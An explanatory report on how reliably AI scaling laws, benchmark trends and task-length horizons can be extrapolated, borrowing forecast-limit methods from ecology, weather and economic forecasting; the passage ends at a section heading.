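# How Far Ahead Scaling Laws and Benchmark Trends Can Be Trusted

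## Three AI trends and what it means to extend them

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often extend a measured trend past its last data point. Three trends are common: the prediction error of language models against the computing power used to train them, the best score on a set of tests against the date, and the length of task that an AI can complete against the date. Each has looked like a straight line for long stretches on suitably chosen axes. A straight line is easy to extend, but it is harder to know where to stop. Ecologists, meteorologists and economists measure how quickly their forecasts lose accuracy as they look further ahead. No standard estimate of that kind exists for AI, even though some of the models behind AI forecasts increasingly shape expectations and investment, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) of the research organisation RAND write in *Artificial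 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

### The three trends

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve these predictions. Training compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

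Loss is the score for those guesses, and lower is better. It is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero. Some developers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is the same as loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and behave as assistants, among other things. Kaplan (2026) makes this point for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A falling loss therefore reflects only part of what makes a current model useful.

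A scaling law links loss to compute. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the usual form:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is training compute, *L*∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and *A* and α are constants that researchers fit to past runs. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−α). If α is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase removes about 11% of that excess, and halving it takes roughly a million times the compute, which is why the axes are logarithmic.

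Labs rarely publish their loss figures, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's trend since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight segments to this trend for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99, GPT-4's at about 0.91 and its newer models' below 0.8, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026).

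However, OpenAI's curve is plotted against release date, while a scaling law is plotted against compute. The curve combines the effects of bigger training runs and better methods, so it can't by itself confirm or refute a scaling law. Scores also can't be compared directly across companies. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) cautions that they also depend on the training data and on how a model's software splits text into tokens.

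A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a benchmark trend usually follows the best score any model has reached so far. Trends on single benchmarks are short because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues write. The best models then all score near the maximum, and the test no longer separates them. Merging many benchmarks into a single scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does, is one way to get a longer trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place above the earlier trend.

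The third trend is in the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR times skilled humans on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the task length is doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

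### Beyond the last data point

Interpolation means reading a value off a fitted line between two measurements, and extrapolation means reading one beyond the last measurement. The only support for an extrapolated value is the assumption that the line keeps its shape past the data.

Every forecast extrapolates in time, since nobody has data from next year, but it may not extrapolate in compute. If a developer has fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP, predicting the loss of a new 10²⁴ FLOP run is interpolation. Developers mostly want to extrapolate in compute too, using a few small pilot runs to predict one large run. Zhao and Ren warn that a fitted exponent describes one family of models over the range of the fit, and that uncertainty about the exponent matters more with each power of ten between the largest pilot and the new run. A change in the training data or method can also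 move the curve itself, and an error band around the old fit doesn't account for that change.

People who extend a trend line may be making either a forecast or a projection. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with probabilities, while a projection is a claim about what follows if certain conditions hold, such as the old slope continuing. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes one of each. In January 2026 the best model in METR's software tests could handle tasks that take humans about five hours, and that length had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. The projection from extending that trend was somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra then allowed for the chance that the trend had sped up, and forecast a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By early March METR had estimated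 about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6 (95% interval 5.3 to 66), and Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative.

If the outcome is far from 24 hours, the median forecast was a bad one, whatever the reason. The projection of 20 hours is conditional on the doubling time staying the same, so if the doubling time changes, a miss doesn't show that the projection was wrong. This makes projections hard to disprove, and anyone who plans around one has to consider how likely its condition is to hold.

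OpenAI's loss figures show how much a projection can depend on which slope it assumes. According to overfeed.news's list of the company's claims, OpenAI links groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the slope since February 2026, but 2.7 years at the slope before that (own calculation: 0.06 divided by 0.156 and by 0.022 per year). Both projections are sound, so a forecaster has to say which slope to expect, or how to weigh the two.

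Conditions can still be useful. Sarma and colleagues want more of them in forecasts for policy, arguing that an official given only a "20 percent chance" learns little about whether any particular action would change that chance.

### Months and orders of magnitude

For the benchmark and task-length trends, the distance of an extrapolation is its lead time, or the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. For a scaling law, the natural distance is the ratio of the new run's compute to that of the largest run in the fit, measured in orders of magnitude, so a run with a hundred times the compute is two orders of magnitude away.

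Converting orders of magnitude of compute into years requires a growth rate. If the compute behind frontier models grows by a factor of *g* each year, then *d* orders of magnitude take *d* / log₁₀ *g* years. Epoch AI estimates that *g* has been 5 for frontier language models since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6, last updated in November 2026). Since log₁₀ 5 is about 0.70, two orders of magnitude take about 2.9 years. The table gives the times for several growth rates (own calculation from Epoch AI's figures).

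| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | One order of magnitude | Two orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | Top of the interval for frontier language models | 15 months | 2.6 years |
| 5× | Central estimate for frontier language models since 2020 | 17 months | 2.9 years |
| 4.4× | AI models of all kinds since 2010 | 19 months | 3.1 years |
| 4× | Bottom of the interval for frontier language models | 20 months | 3.3 years |
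| 3.6× | Central estimate, if training runs stop getting longer | 22 months | 3.6 years |
| 2.5× | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 30 months | 5.0 years |

The two slowest rates allow for the possibility that compute won't keep growing as fast as it has. Part of the growth has come from letting training run longer, by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that frontier developers will reach that length around 2027. Annual growth would then fall from a factor of 5 to 3.6 (5 divided by 1.4), unless developers make up the difference with more chips. The top labs have also been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI points out that this can't continue once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute. Their growth would then depend on total chip production. If frontier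 training slowed to the growth rate of chip sales, two orders of magnitude would take five years. Converting orders of magnitude into years is therefore itself a projection, and "about three years" holds only while compute grows as it has since 2020.

Even a correct conversion gives only the size of the largest training runs. OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Don't Worry About the Vase credits nearly all of the company's progress in that period to later training stages and the shift to reasoning models. At Epoch AI's rate, frontier compute would have grown by about two orders of magnitude over the same period. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP each, a fifth of the figure for Grok 4 (statement relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's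 Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong). So even if a scaling law holds for two more orders of magnitude, it does not by itself give the loss of the best model three years from now, because developers will probably have changed the training method it describes by then.

### Two meanings of "horizon"

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines METR's 50% "time horizon" as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the number measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review has remarked on common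 misreadings of the measure.

Ecologists use "forecast horizon" to mean how far ahead a forecast can reach before it is no longer good enough to use. This is unrelated to METR's horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete. AI could complete ever longer tasks while predictions of next year's task length got worse. "A horizon of six months" might therefore mean that an AI can complete tasks that take a person six months, or that a forecast is usable up to six months ahead.

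To avoid confusion, this report calls METR's measure the task-length horizon and the ecologists' measure the forecast limit. The forecast limit is the distance, in time or compute, at which a forecast's average score falls below a stated threshold, the lowest score at which the forecast is still useful for a given purpose.

The score in question is usually skill, which compares a forecast with a baseline forecast, a rule so simple that anybody could apply it ("no change", say, or "the old trend continues"). One common form is

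$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The same forecast and outcome can therefore give different scores against different baselines. Suppose the task-length horizon reaches 40 hours, or one working week, by the end of 2026. Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours would then be 0.74 doublings too low. A baseline of no change from five hours would be 3 doublings too low, giving Cotra's forecast a skill score of 0.75. A baseline that continues the old trend to 20 hours would be only 1 doubling too low, and the skill score would fall to 0.26. These scores are this report's own calculation, which ignores the longer tasks that METR added during the year.

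A single forecast gives little evidence of how well a method works, and outcomes are slow to arrive. Researchers can get more cases from a hindcast, or backtest, in which they fit the method only to data available at some past date and score its predictions against later results.

The question of how far ahead these trends can be trusted is still too vague to test, because the answer depends on who is asking. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their longer timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own. An agency watching for that would want to know whether the 3.6-month doubling predicts the task-length horizon six months ahead to within one doubling, and more accurately than the slower trend of 2019 to 2025. Under the rule Pachocki has in mind, labs would agree on limits to loss and hold at each one until they can understand and monitor their models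 well enough. A lab following that rule would need to know how many months before a training run it can predict which side of the limit the model will fall on, and an error of a few hundredths in the predicted loss could make that prediction wrong. To test how far ahead a forecast from each of the three trends is still informative, we therefore need to specify the quantity, the baseline, the accuracy required and the decision it serves.

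## The forecast limit in ecology and meteorology

The idea that forecasts have a limit goes back at least to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who showed in the 1960s that a tiny error in today's weather map can grow until it ruins the forecast. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, turned this idea into a procedure for finding the limit of any forecast that can be checked against an outcome. The forecaster chooses a variable, a score and a threshold, scores many forecasts at each distance into the future, and looks for the distance at which the average score drops below the threshold.

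A forecast limit can be a distance in space as well as a length of time. Using counts from the North American Breeding Bird Survey, Petchey and colleagues treated the mix of species on one survey route as a forecast of the mix on another. On average, the correlation between two routes' counts weakens with distance, and it falls below 0.7, the threshold for a good enough forecast, at just over 600 km.

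Individual forecasts do better or worse than the average, so a forecast limit should come with a range. The limit also depends on the score used. Some scores measure error in the variable's units, and others measure the share of variation that the forecast explains. A common score for yes-or-no predictions runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, which makes mediocre forecasts look good to readers who expect the scale to start at zero.

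### Simulated populations and real plankton

To find out what shortens a limit, Petchey and colleagues used the Ricker model, which gives the size of a population in one generation from its size in the generation before:

$$N_{t+1} = N_t\,e^{\,r(1 - N_t/K)}$$

Here *N* is the population, *r* is its growth rate and *K* is the number the environment can support. When *r* is large, the population overshoots *K*, crashes and overshoots again in an irregular pattern, even though nothing in the equation is random.

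One run of the model served as the truth. A second run, with slightly wrong values for the growth rate, the starting population or the speed at which *K* changes, served as the forecast. Without these errors, the two runs would match forever. With them, the correlation between forecast and truth started near 1 and dropped to near zero within 30 generations. The errors also interacted. If the growth rate was uncertain enough, a better count of the starting population did not extend the forecast limit. When the true population included chance births and deaths, the limit came very early, whatever else the forecaster knew.

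Real populations are harder to study because long records are rare. One of the best comes from a plankton community that researchers took from the Baltic Sea, kept in a laboratory tank for about eight years and sampled 690 times. A neural network fitted to this record explained 70 to 90% of the variation at short lead times, but the community was predictable for only 15 to 30 days. That is at most about 1% of the record's length (own calculation), so a long history doesn't guarantee a long forecast limit. Even 690 samples were too few to settle why some kinds of plankton were more predictable than others. Limits looked shorter for organisms with more feeding links, but the strongest result Petchey and colleagues got had a p-value of 0.055, which just missed the usual standard for significance.

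### The chaos formula

For a chaotic system with known equations, there is a shortcut. Suppose that two runs of the system start a small distance δ₀ apart. After *t* steps the gap is about δ₀e^(λ*t*), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which nearby paths separate. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, setting the gap equal to Δ and solving for time gives the forecast limit:

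$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

In one simple chaotic population model, λ is about 0.18 per generation. With a starting error of 0.00001 and a tolerance of 0.1, the error can grow 10,000-fold before the forecast fails, so *T* is ln(10,000)/0.18, or about 51 generations. Measuring the starting population ten times more accurately adds only ln(10)/0.18, or about 13 generations. Doubling the limit to 102 generations would require a starting error 10,000 times smaller (own calculation). A lower λ would help much more, but λ is a property of the system that better instruments can't change. If λ is negative, errors shrink and the formula gives no limit.

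The formula assumes a single growth rate, but in weather, errors in small features such as individual storm clouds grow faster than errors in large pressure systems, and then spread to those larger systems. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) traces how estimates of the time it takes an error to double fell from five days in 1966 to as little as 1.5 days in 2002. Making the starting error ten times smaller extends the limit by 3.3 doubling times, which is 17 days using the 1966 estimate and five using the 2002 one (own calculation). In 1969 Lorenz calculated that for some systems the limit stays finite however small the starting error is. For one version of his model of the atmosphere, the limit was 16.8 days.

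### Potential, actual and relative limits

Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), in *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited*, put the procedure into a general form. If ε*t* is the difference between forecast and outcome at lead time *t*, *S* is the score and ϱ is the threshold, then the forecast limit is

$$\hat{h} = \min\{\,t : S(\varepsilon_t) < \varrho\,\}$$

or the first lead time at which the score falls below the threshold. What this number means depends on what the forecaster compares the forecast with.

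To find the *actual* limit, forecasters compare forecasts with observations and apply an externally set threshold, such as an error of 1.5 °C. The journal version, *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), calls this the absolute limit. The *relative* limit also uses observations, but its threshold comes from a baseline forecast. It is the lead time at which the model's error exceeds the baseline's, so the skill score drops below zero. The *potential* limit needs no observations. The forecaster treats the model as perfect, runs it many times from slightly different starting points, and finds the lead time at which the runs differ about as much as the model ordinarily varies over the long run.

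The actual and relative limits can differ a lot for the same forecast, as they did in a 14-day test on soil temperature. Wesselkamp and colleagues started aiLand, a machine-learning copy of a physical land-surface model, from measurements at 13 stations in France. The baseline was the physical model, started without those measurements. The table gives the median limits across stations.

| Soil layer | Actual limit (error within 1.5 °C) | Relative limit (better than the physical model) |
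|---|---|---|
| Surface | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| First layer below | 14 days (end of test) | Nearly 2 days |
| Second layer below | 14 days (end of test) | 4 days |

In the deepest soil layer, aiLand and the physical model were both accurate enough to use for the full two weeks, but aiLand had no advantage after four days. At the surface, aiLand kept its advantage for 12 hours, but for half of that time neither forecast was accurate enough to use. The actual limit, which is how long a forecast stays accurate enough, is relevant to somebody who only needs a soil temperature, while the relative limit, which is how long aiLand beats the physical model, is relevant to somebody deciding whether the measurements were worth collecting. Wesselkamp explains in *Predictability or pondering prediction* that deeper soil is more predictable because it depends less on the weather above it.

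Relative limits depend heavily on the baseline. *Persistence* predicts that conditions will stay as they are now, and *climatology* predicts what is usual for the time of year. In *Skilful probabilistic medium-range precipitation and temperature forecasts over Vietnam*, for example, a forecast has skill relative to persistence if it beats a distribution built around the previous day's value, and relative to climatology if it beats one built from the same dates in earlier years. Persistence is usually hard to beat for tomorrow and easy to beat for next month, and the reverse is true of climatology.

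Potential limits have a different weakness because they depend on the model. In a simulation of two competing populations, Wesselkamp and colleagues found potential limits of 25 and 27 generations, but fewer than ten when the populations were approaching an overshoot and crash. The Lyapunov exponents for this system were negative, so the chaos formula would have given no limit. These exponents measure the average rate of error growth, which can hide periods when forecasts fail quickly.

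### When a forecast has no information left

A forecast has nothing left to offer when it does no better than the long-run average. Buizza and Leutbecher looked for this point in the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre runs its model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the runs gives a probability for each outcome. The baseline was a set of 100 weather sequences from the same season in the previous 20 years. To compare the two, they used the continuous ranked probability score:

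$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge x_{\text{obs}}\}\big)^2\,dx$$

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of a value of *x* or less, and the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the value that occurred. The score is zero when the forecast puts all its probability on that value, and it grows as the probability moves further away.

The forecasts started on 107 dates between July 2012 and July 2013 and ran for 32 days. The limit was the lead time at which the model's advantage over the baseline stopped being statistically significant at the 99% level. For conditions at a single place and moment, the limit was 16 to 23 days, depending on the variable and region. It was longer for averages, increasing by about half a day for each extra day of averaging. Removing the model's known biases also extended the limit, from 12.5 to 22 days for tropical temperatures at an altitude of about 1.5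 km.

Researchers dispute whether weather is predictable beyond that. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions until the forecast matched weather that had already happened. For 27.5 days, forecasts from these conditions kept a correlation of at least 0.6 with the observed pressure pattern, a common standard for usefulness. At 33 days they were still statistically better than the ordinary forecasts. Finding the right starting conditions requires knowing the outcome, so nobody can use this method to forecast next month. When the adjusted conditions were used in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the gain therefore came from compensating for faults in GraphCast.

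Vonich and Hakim think the large-scale atmosphere may be this predictable, but the AI models may also understate how fast errors grow. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack the very fast growth of tiny errors seen in physical models, and traced this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. In a simplified test system, errors grew about one-eighth as fast in an AI model that had seen only the large, slow variables as in the true equations. By the chaos formula, that would make the limit eight times as long (own calculation). *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same weakness in four more recent AI models. The researchers checked the better forecasts of large-scale weather against data, so those improvements are real. Evidence for a longer potential limit is much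 weaker when it comes only from rerunning such a model, because the missing error growth makes the limit look longer.

Economic forecasts stay informative for longer than weather forecasts, but still for less than a year in most cases. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, call a forecast uninformative at lead time *h* if

$$E\big[(Y_{t+h} - \hat{Y}_{t+h})^2\big] \ge E\big[(Y_{t+h} - \mu)^2\big]$$

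where *Y* is the outcome, *Ŷ* the forecast and μ the long-run mean. In other words, its average squared error is at least as large as that of somebody who always predicts the mean. Their method tests the current quarter first, then the next one, and so on until a forecast fails. One version compares the two errors directly, and another asks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. A forecast that is consistently too high can fail on error and still pass on correlation.

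They applied both tests to averages of professional forecasts for seven large economies and the euro area, mostly from 1996 to 2016. The median limit for quarterly growth in gross domestic product was 1.5 quarters on the error test and two on the correlation test. For Italy, the limits were one and five quarters, respectively. Both medians were three quarters for consumer prices, but this doesn't mean that inflation is easier to predict, because the inflation figures covered a whole year and forecasters already knew part of that year's price change. In *The trouble with predictions* (2018), the same researchers, Breitung and Knüppel, calculate that a three-quarter limit for annual inflation means that forecasts of quarterly inflation are informative only for the current quarter.

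Forecasters seem to know when they have run out of information. In 2016, the longer forecasts for US inflation settled at about 2.3%, close to the average of 2.27% over the period. A single run of a weather model, by contrast, keeps producing specific weather long after the details have become arbitrary. Its squared error eventually reaches twice the natural variance, which is a skill score of −1 against the long-run mean (own calculation). Anybody who publishes a single confident number at a long lead time also risks doing worse than the long-run mean.

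### Cases that strain the definition

An obvious objection is that the threshold is arbitrary. Petchey and colleagues use 0.5 for the Ricker model, 0.6 for the plankton and 0.7 for the birds. They say that arbitrary values are fine for basic research, but that a forecast's users should set the threshold for applied work. The choice can change the limit greatly. Wesselkamp and colleagues tested a forest model near Freiburg and counted a forecast as good until the predicted tree height fell into a neighbouring class in the foresters' yield tables. For Norway spruce, the average limit was 35 years into the simulation. When they allowed an error of two classes instead of one, the limit for three of the five tree species moved to the end of the simulation. They reconstructed the "observed" heights partly from those same tables, so the figures illustrate the method more than they test the model.

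A threshold based on statistical significance depends on the number of forecasts, so it is less objective than it looks. For a standard map of air pressure in the northern hemisphere, Buizza and Leutbecher found a limit of about 21 days using all 107 start dates. When they used only 28 dates spread over the year, the limit was 18.5 days. The forecasts were no worse, but a small advantage was harder to detect with fewer of them. It is better to plot the limit against the threshold, as Wesselkamp and colleagues did for the forest model, so that readers can look up the limit for the accuracy they need.

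The definition also assumes that skill falls with distance, which is not always true. Petchey and colleagues looked at predictions of which newly introduced plants the caterpillars of European butterflies and moths would eat. The predictions were better for plants only distantly related to the insects' known food plants. Many of these insects keep to one plant family, so it is easy to predict that they will ignore plants from other families, but hard to predict which close relatives of their food plants they will accept. Forecasts of extinction risk can be fairly certain for the near and far future but uncertain in between. *Variability of ENSO Forecast Skill in 2‐Year Global Reforecasts* covers forecasts of El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, started in November across the 20th century. Persistence loses all its skill after the first spring, while the climate model's skill levels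 off between 0.4 and 0.7 for about another year. A threshold in the middle of such a plateau could put the limit almost anywhere along it.

If skill falls below the threshold and recovers at longer lead times, the step-by-step test of Breitung and Knüppel would stop at the first crossing and miss the recovery. It is then more useful to list the ranges of lead time in which the forecast works than to give a single limit.

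Two forecasts can also have the same limit and be good for quite different things. The skill scores in this table are invented.

| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both methods have a limit of 12 months. Method A is better for a planner who needs a forecast six months ahead, and method B is better for one who can accept modest skill at 18 months. If the threshold rises to 0.55, the limit drops to about 11 months for A and six months for B (own calculation, by linear interpolation between the values in the table). The limit is very sensitive to the threshold when the curve falls slowly, so the curve should always be reported with the limit.

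### What carries over to AI trends

The basic procedure carries over well to scaling laws and benchmark trends, since hindcasts can supply the past forecasts it needs. It also works when distance is measured in training compute. Predicting a large training run from small ones is a bit like predicting the birds on a distant route, with orders of magnitude in place of kilometres. Actual and relative limits both make sense here, and the soil test is a good reason to report both. A method can predict next year's benchmark scores accurately and still do no better than a straight-line extrapolation of the old trend.

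The usual baselines are poorly suited to AI forecasts. Inflation and air pressure vary around a stable average, but AI capabilities have no normal level to return to. Breitung and Knüppel warn that when a series drifts without such a level, skill measured against the long-run mean approaches 1 regardless of the forecast's quality. For example, a quantity that doubles every six months for five years takes the values 0 to 10 when counted in doublings at six-month intervals, and these values have a variance of 10. A forecaster who is always wrong by two doublings, or a factor of four, has an average squared error of 4 and a skill score of 0.6 against the mean. If the trend and the errors continue for another five years, the variance rises to about 37 and the skill score to 0.89, although the forecasts are no better (own calculation). A baseline that extended the trend would have made no errors.

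Breitung and Knüppel recommend testing forecasts of changes instead of levels for such series. For AI, this means testing whether a method predicts the growth rate of the task-length horizon better than the assumption that growth continues at its old rate. The baseline should use only information available when the forecast was made. The journal version, *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2021), adds a test of this kind that compares each forecast with the average of the data available at the time.

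A bigger problem is that AI has only one short history. The task-length trend begins in 2019. By the end of 2026 it will contain 15 separate six-month stretches, seven of a year and three of two years (own calculation), and a forecaster has to use some of them to fit the first trend line. Using more start dates gives more forecasts, but these overlap, so one surprising year makes many of them wrong together. In simulations by Breitung and Knüppel, tests with 50 forecasts found the correct limit only about 60% of the time in a fairly easy case. In a harder case, where skill faded gradually but never quite vanished, the tests usually put the limit at one step and correctly put it at four steps or more only 1 to 3% of the time. A test with a handful of AI forecasts that finds no skill at two years is therefore weak evidence that none exists. It is better to report both the longest lead time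 with demonstrated skill and the shortest one at which the method has clearly failed.

The chaos formula and the potential limit don't carry over to AI progress. Nobody has equations for it or can rerun the years since 2019 from a slightly different start to see how far the outcomes spread. Extended trends also go wrong in a different way, mostly because the slope is wrong or changes. A forecaster can simulate many futures from a fitted trend and measure their spread, but that spread comes from the forecaster's assumptions, much as the long limits of the AI weather models reflect their training data. Scaling laws are a partial exception because a developer can train many small models under controlled conditions, leave some out of the fit and check the predictions against those, as an ecologist would with replicated experiments. The largest run, however, is usually done only once.

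Long forecasts can also predict values beyond the range that existing measurements can check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends a combined capability trend by three years and predicts a task-length horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028. Its 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks, a factor of more than 11, or about 3.5 doublings. Even the lower end is at least 104 hours of work (own calculation, with a 40-hour week). But Fithian puts the longest tasks with human times at about 30 hours, and sees no reason to expect that longer tasks would follow the nearly straight-line relation found so far. Unless METR or somebody else times people on much longer tasks, it may be impossible in 2028 to tell a correct forecast from one that is off by several doublings.

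A forecast limit applies only to conditions like those in which it was measured. Wesselkamp and colleagues give the example of a meteorite strike, after which no ecological forecast would hold. Weather forecasters can mostly ignore this problem because the physics of the atmosphere stays the same, but AI forecasters can't, because new training methods have already changed some of the trends. If such changes are common, a limit measured on hindcasts from a period of steady growth will be too long, and anyone quoting it should name that period.

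## How errors grow when an exponential trend is extended

Exponential trends have their own error formula, separate from the chaos formula, which nobody can apply to AI progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived it for the falling costs of technologies such as solar panels and computer chips, and checked it against thousands of forecasts. They started from Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the law's general form, a technology's unit cost falls by roughly the same percentage every year.

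### Lasting shocks and a misjudged slope

Let *y*ₜ be the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*. The model is a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling. The shock *n*ₜ is that year's random deviation from the average change, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. Each year starts from the previous year's value, so a shock shifts every later value too.

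Suppose a forecaster has *m* past yearly changes. The natural estimate of the drift is their average:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

The values in between cancel out, so only the first and last points affect the slope. The forecast for τ years ahead starts at the latest cost and adds τ times this slope. Subtracting it from the actual outcome leaves two errors:

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

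The sum on the right contains τ independent shocks, each with variance *K*², so its variance is *K*²τ. The other term is the error in the estimated slope, multiplied by τ. The slope estimate is an average of *m* changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*, and multiplying the error by τ multiplies the variance by τ², which gives *K*²τ²/*m*. The two terms are independent because the slope error comes from past shocks and the sum contains only future ones, so their variances add to *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

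The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few changes. Dividing each error by this estimate, *K̂*, puts calm and volatile technologies on one scale. But *K̂* sometimes comes out too small by luck, which makes the divided error look large. Allowing for this gives the normalised mean squared error Ξ, the expected square of the divided error:

$$\Xi(\tau) = \frac{m-1}{m-3}\,A(\tau), \qquad A(\tau) = \tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

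The factor at the front of the formula is 1.67 for *m* = 6 and 1.15 for *m* = 16, and the formula applies only when *m* is above 3. The errors follow a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal, so with six past changes a 95% band extends 2.57 estimated standard deviations either side of the forecast instead of the usual 1.96.

The table shows the case *m* = 6 (own calculation). The factor at the front is the same for every lead time, so it doesn't affect the last column.

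| Lead time | Shocks, τ | Slope, τ²/6 | Total | Standard deviation, relative to one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.0 |
| 3 years | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 years | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3.2 |
| 12 years | 12 | 24 | 36 | 5.6 |

Shocks contribute more error than the slope estimate at first. The two contributions are equal when the lead time is as long as the history, and after that the slope error is larger. If the forecaster knew the slope exactly, the standard deviation of the forecast error at 12 years would be only 3.5 times that at one year.

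### From error growth to a forecast limit

To get a forecast limit from this, choose the largest factor *F* by which the forecast may miss, and how reliably it should stay within that factor. Let *z* be the matching number of standard deviations: 1 for about two forecasts in three, or 1.96 for 95%. The limit is the lead time at which *zK*√(τ + τ²/*m*) reaches ln *F*:

$$\tau^{*} = \frac{m}{2}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{4B}{m}} - 1\right), \qquad B = \left(\frac{\ln F}{zK}\right)^2$$

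For solar modules, *K* is about 0.15. A one-standard-deviation error reaches a factor of two after 8.7 years if the slope is estimated from six past yearly changes, after 14.8 years if it is estimated from 33, and after 21.4 years if it is known perfectly. Even with the full 33-year history, a forecast has a 95% chance of being within a factor of two only up to 4.8 years ahead (own calculations, which treat *K* as known).

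These limits use a fixed error as the threshold. A limit defined relative to a "no change" baseline behaves very differently. The baseline's mean squared error is *K*²τ + μ²τ², while the trend forecast's is *K*²τ + *K*²τ²/*m*. The trend forecast therefore has the smaller error at every lead time if *m* is greater than (*K*/μ)², and at none otherwise. Three years of solar data are enough to meet this condition. With the full history, the skill score against "no change" rises from 0.29 at one year to 0.76 at ten, although the forecast itself gets much worse (own calculation). Beating "no change" on a steadily improving series is therefore weak evidence that a method can forecast far ahead.

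### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

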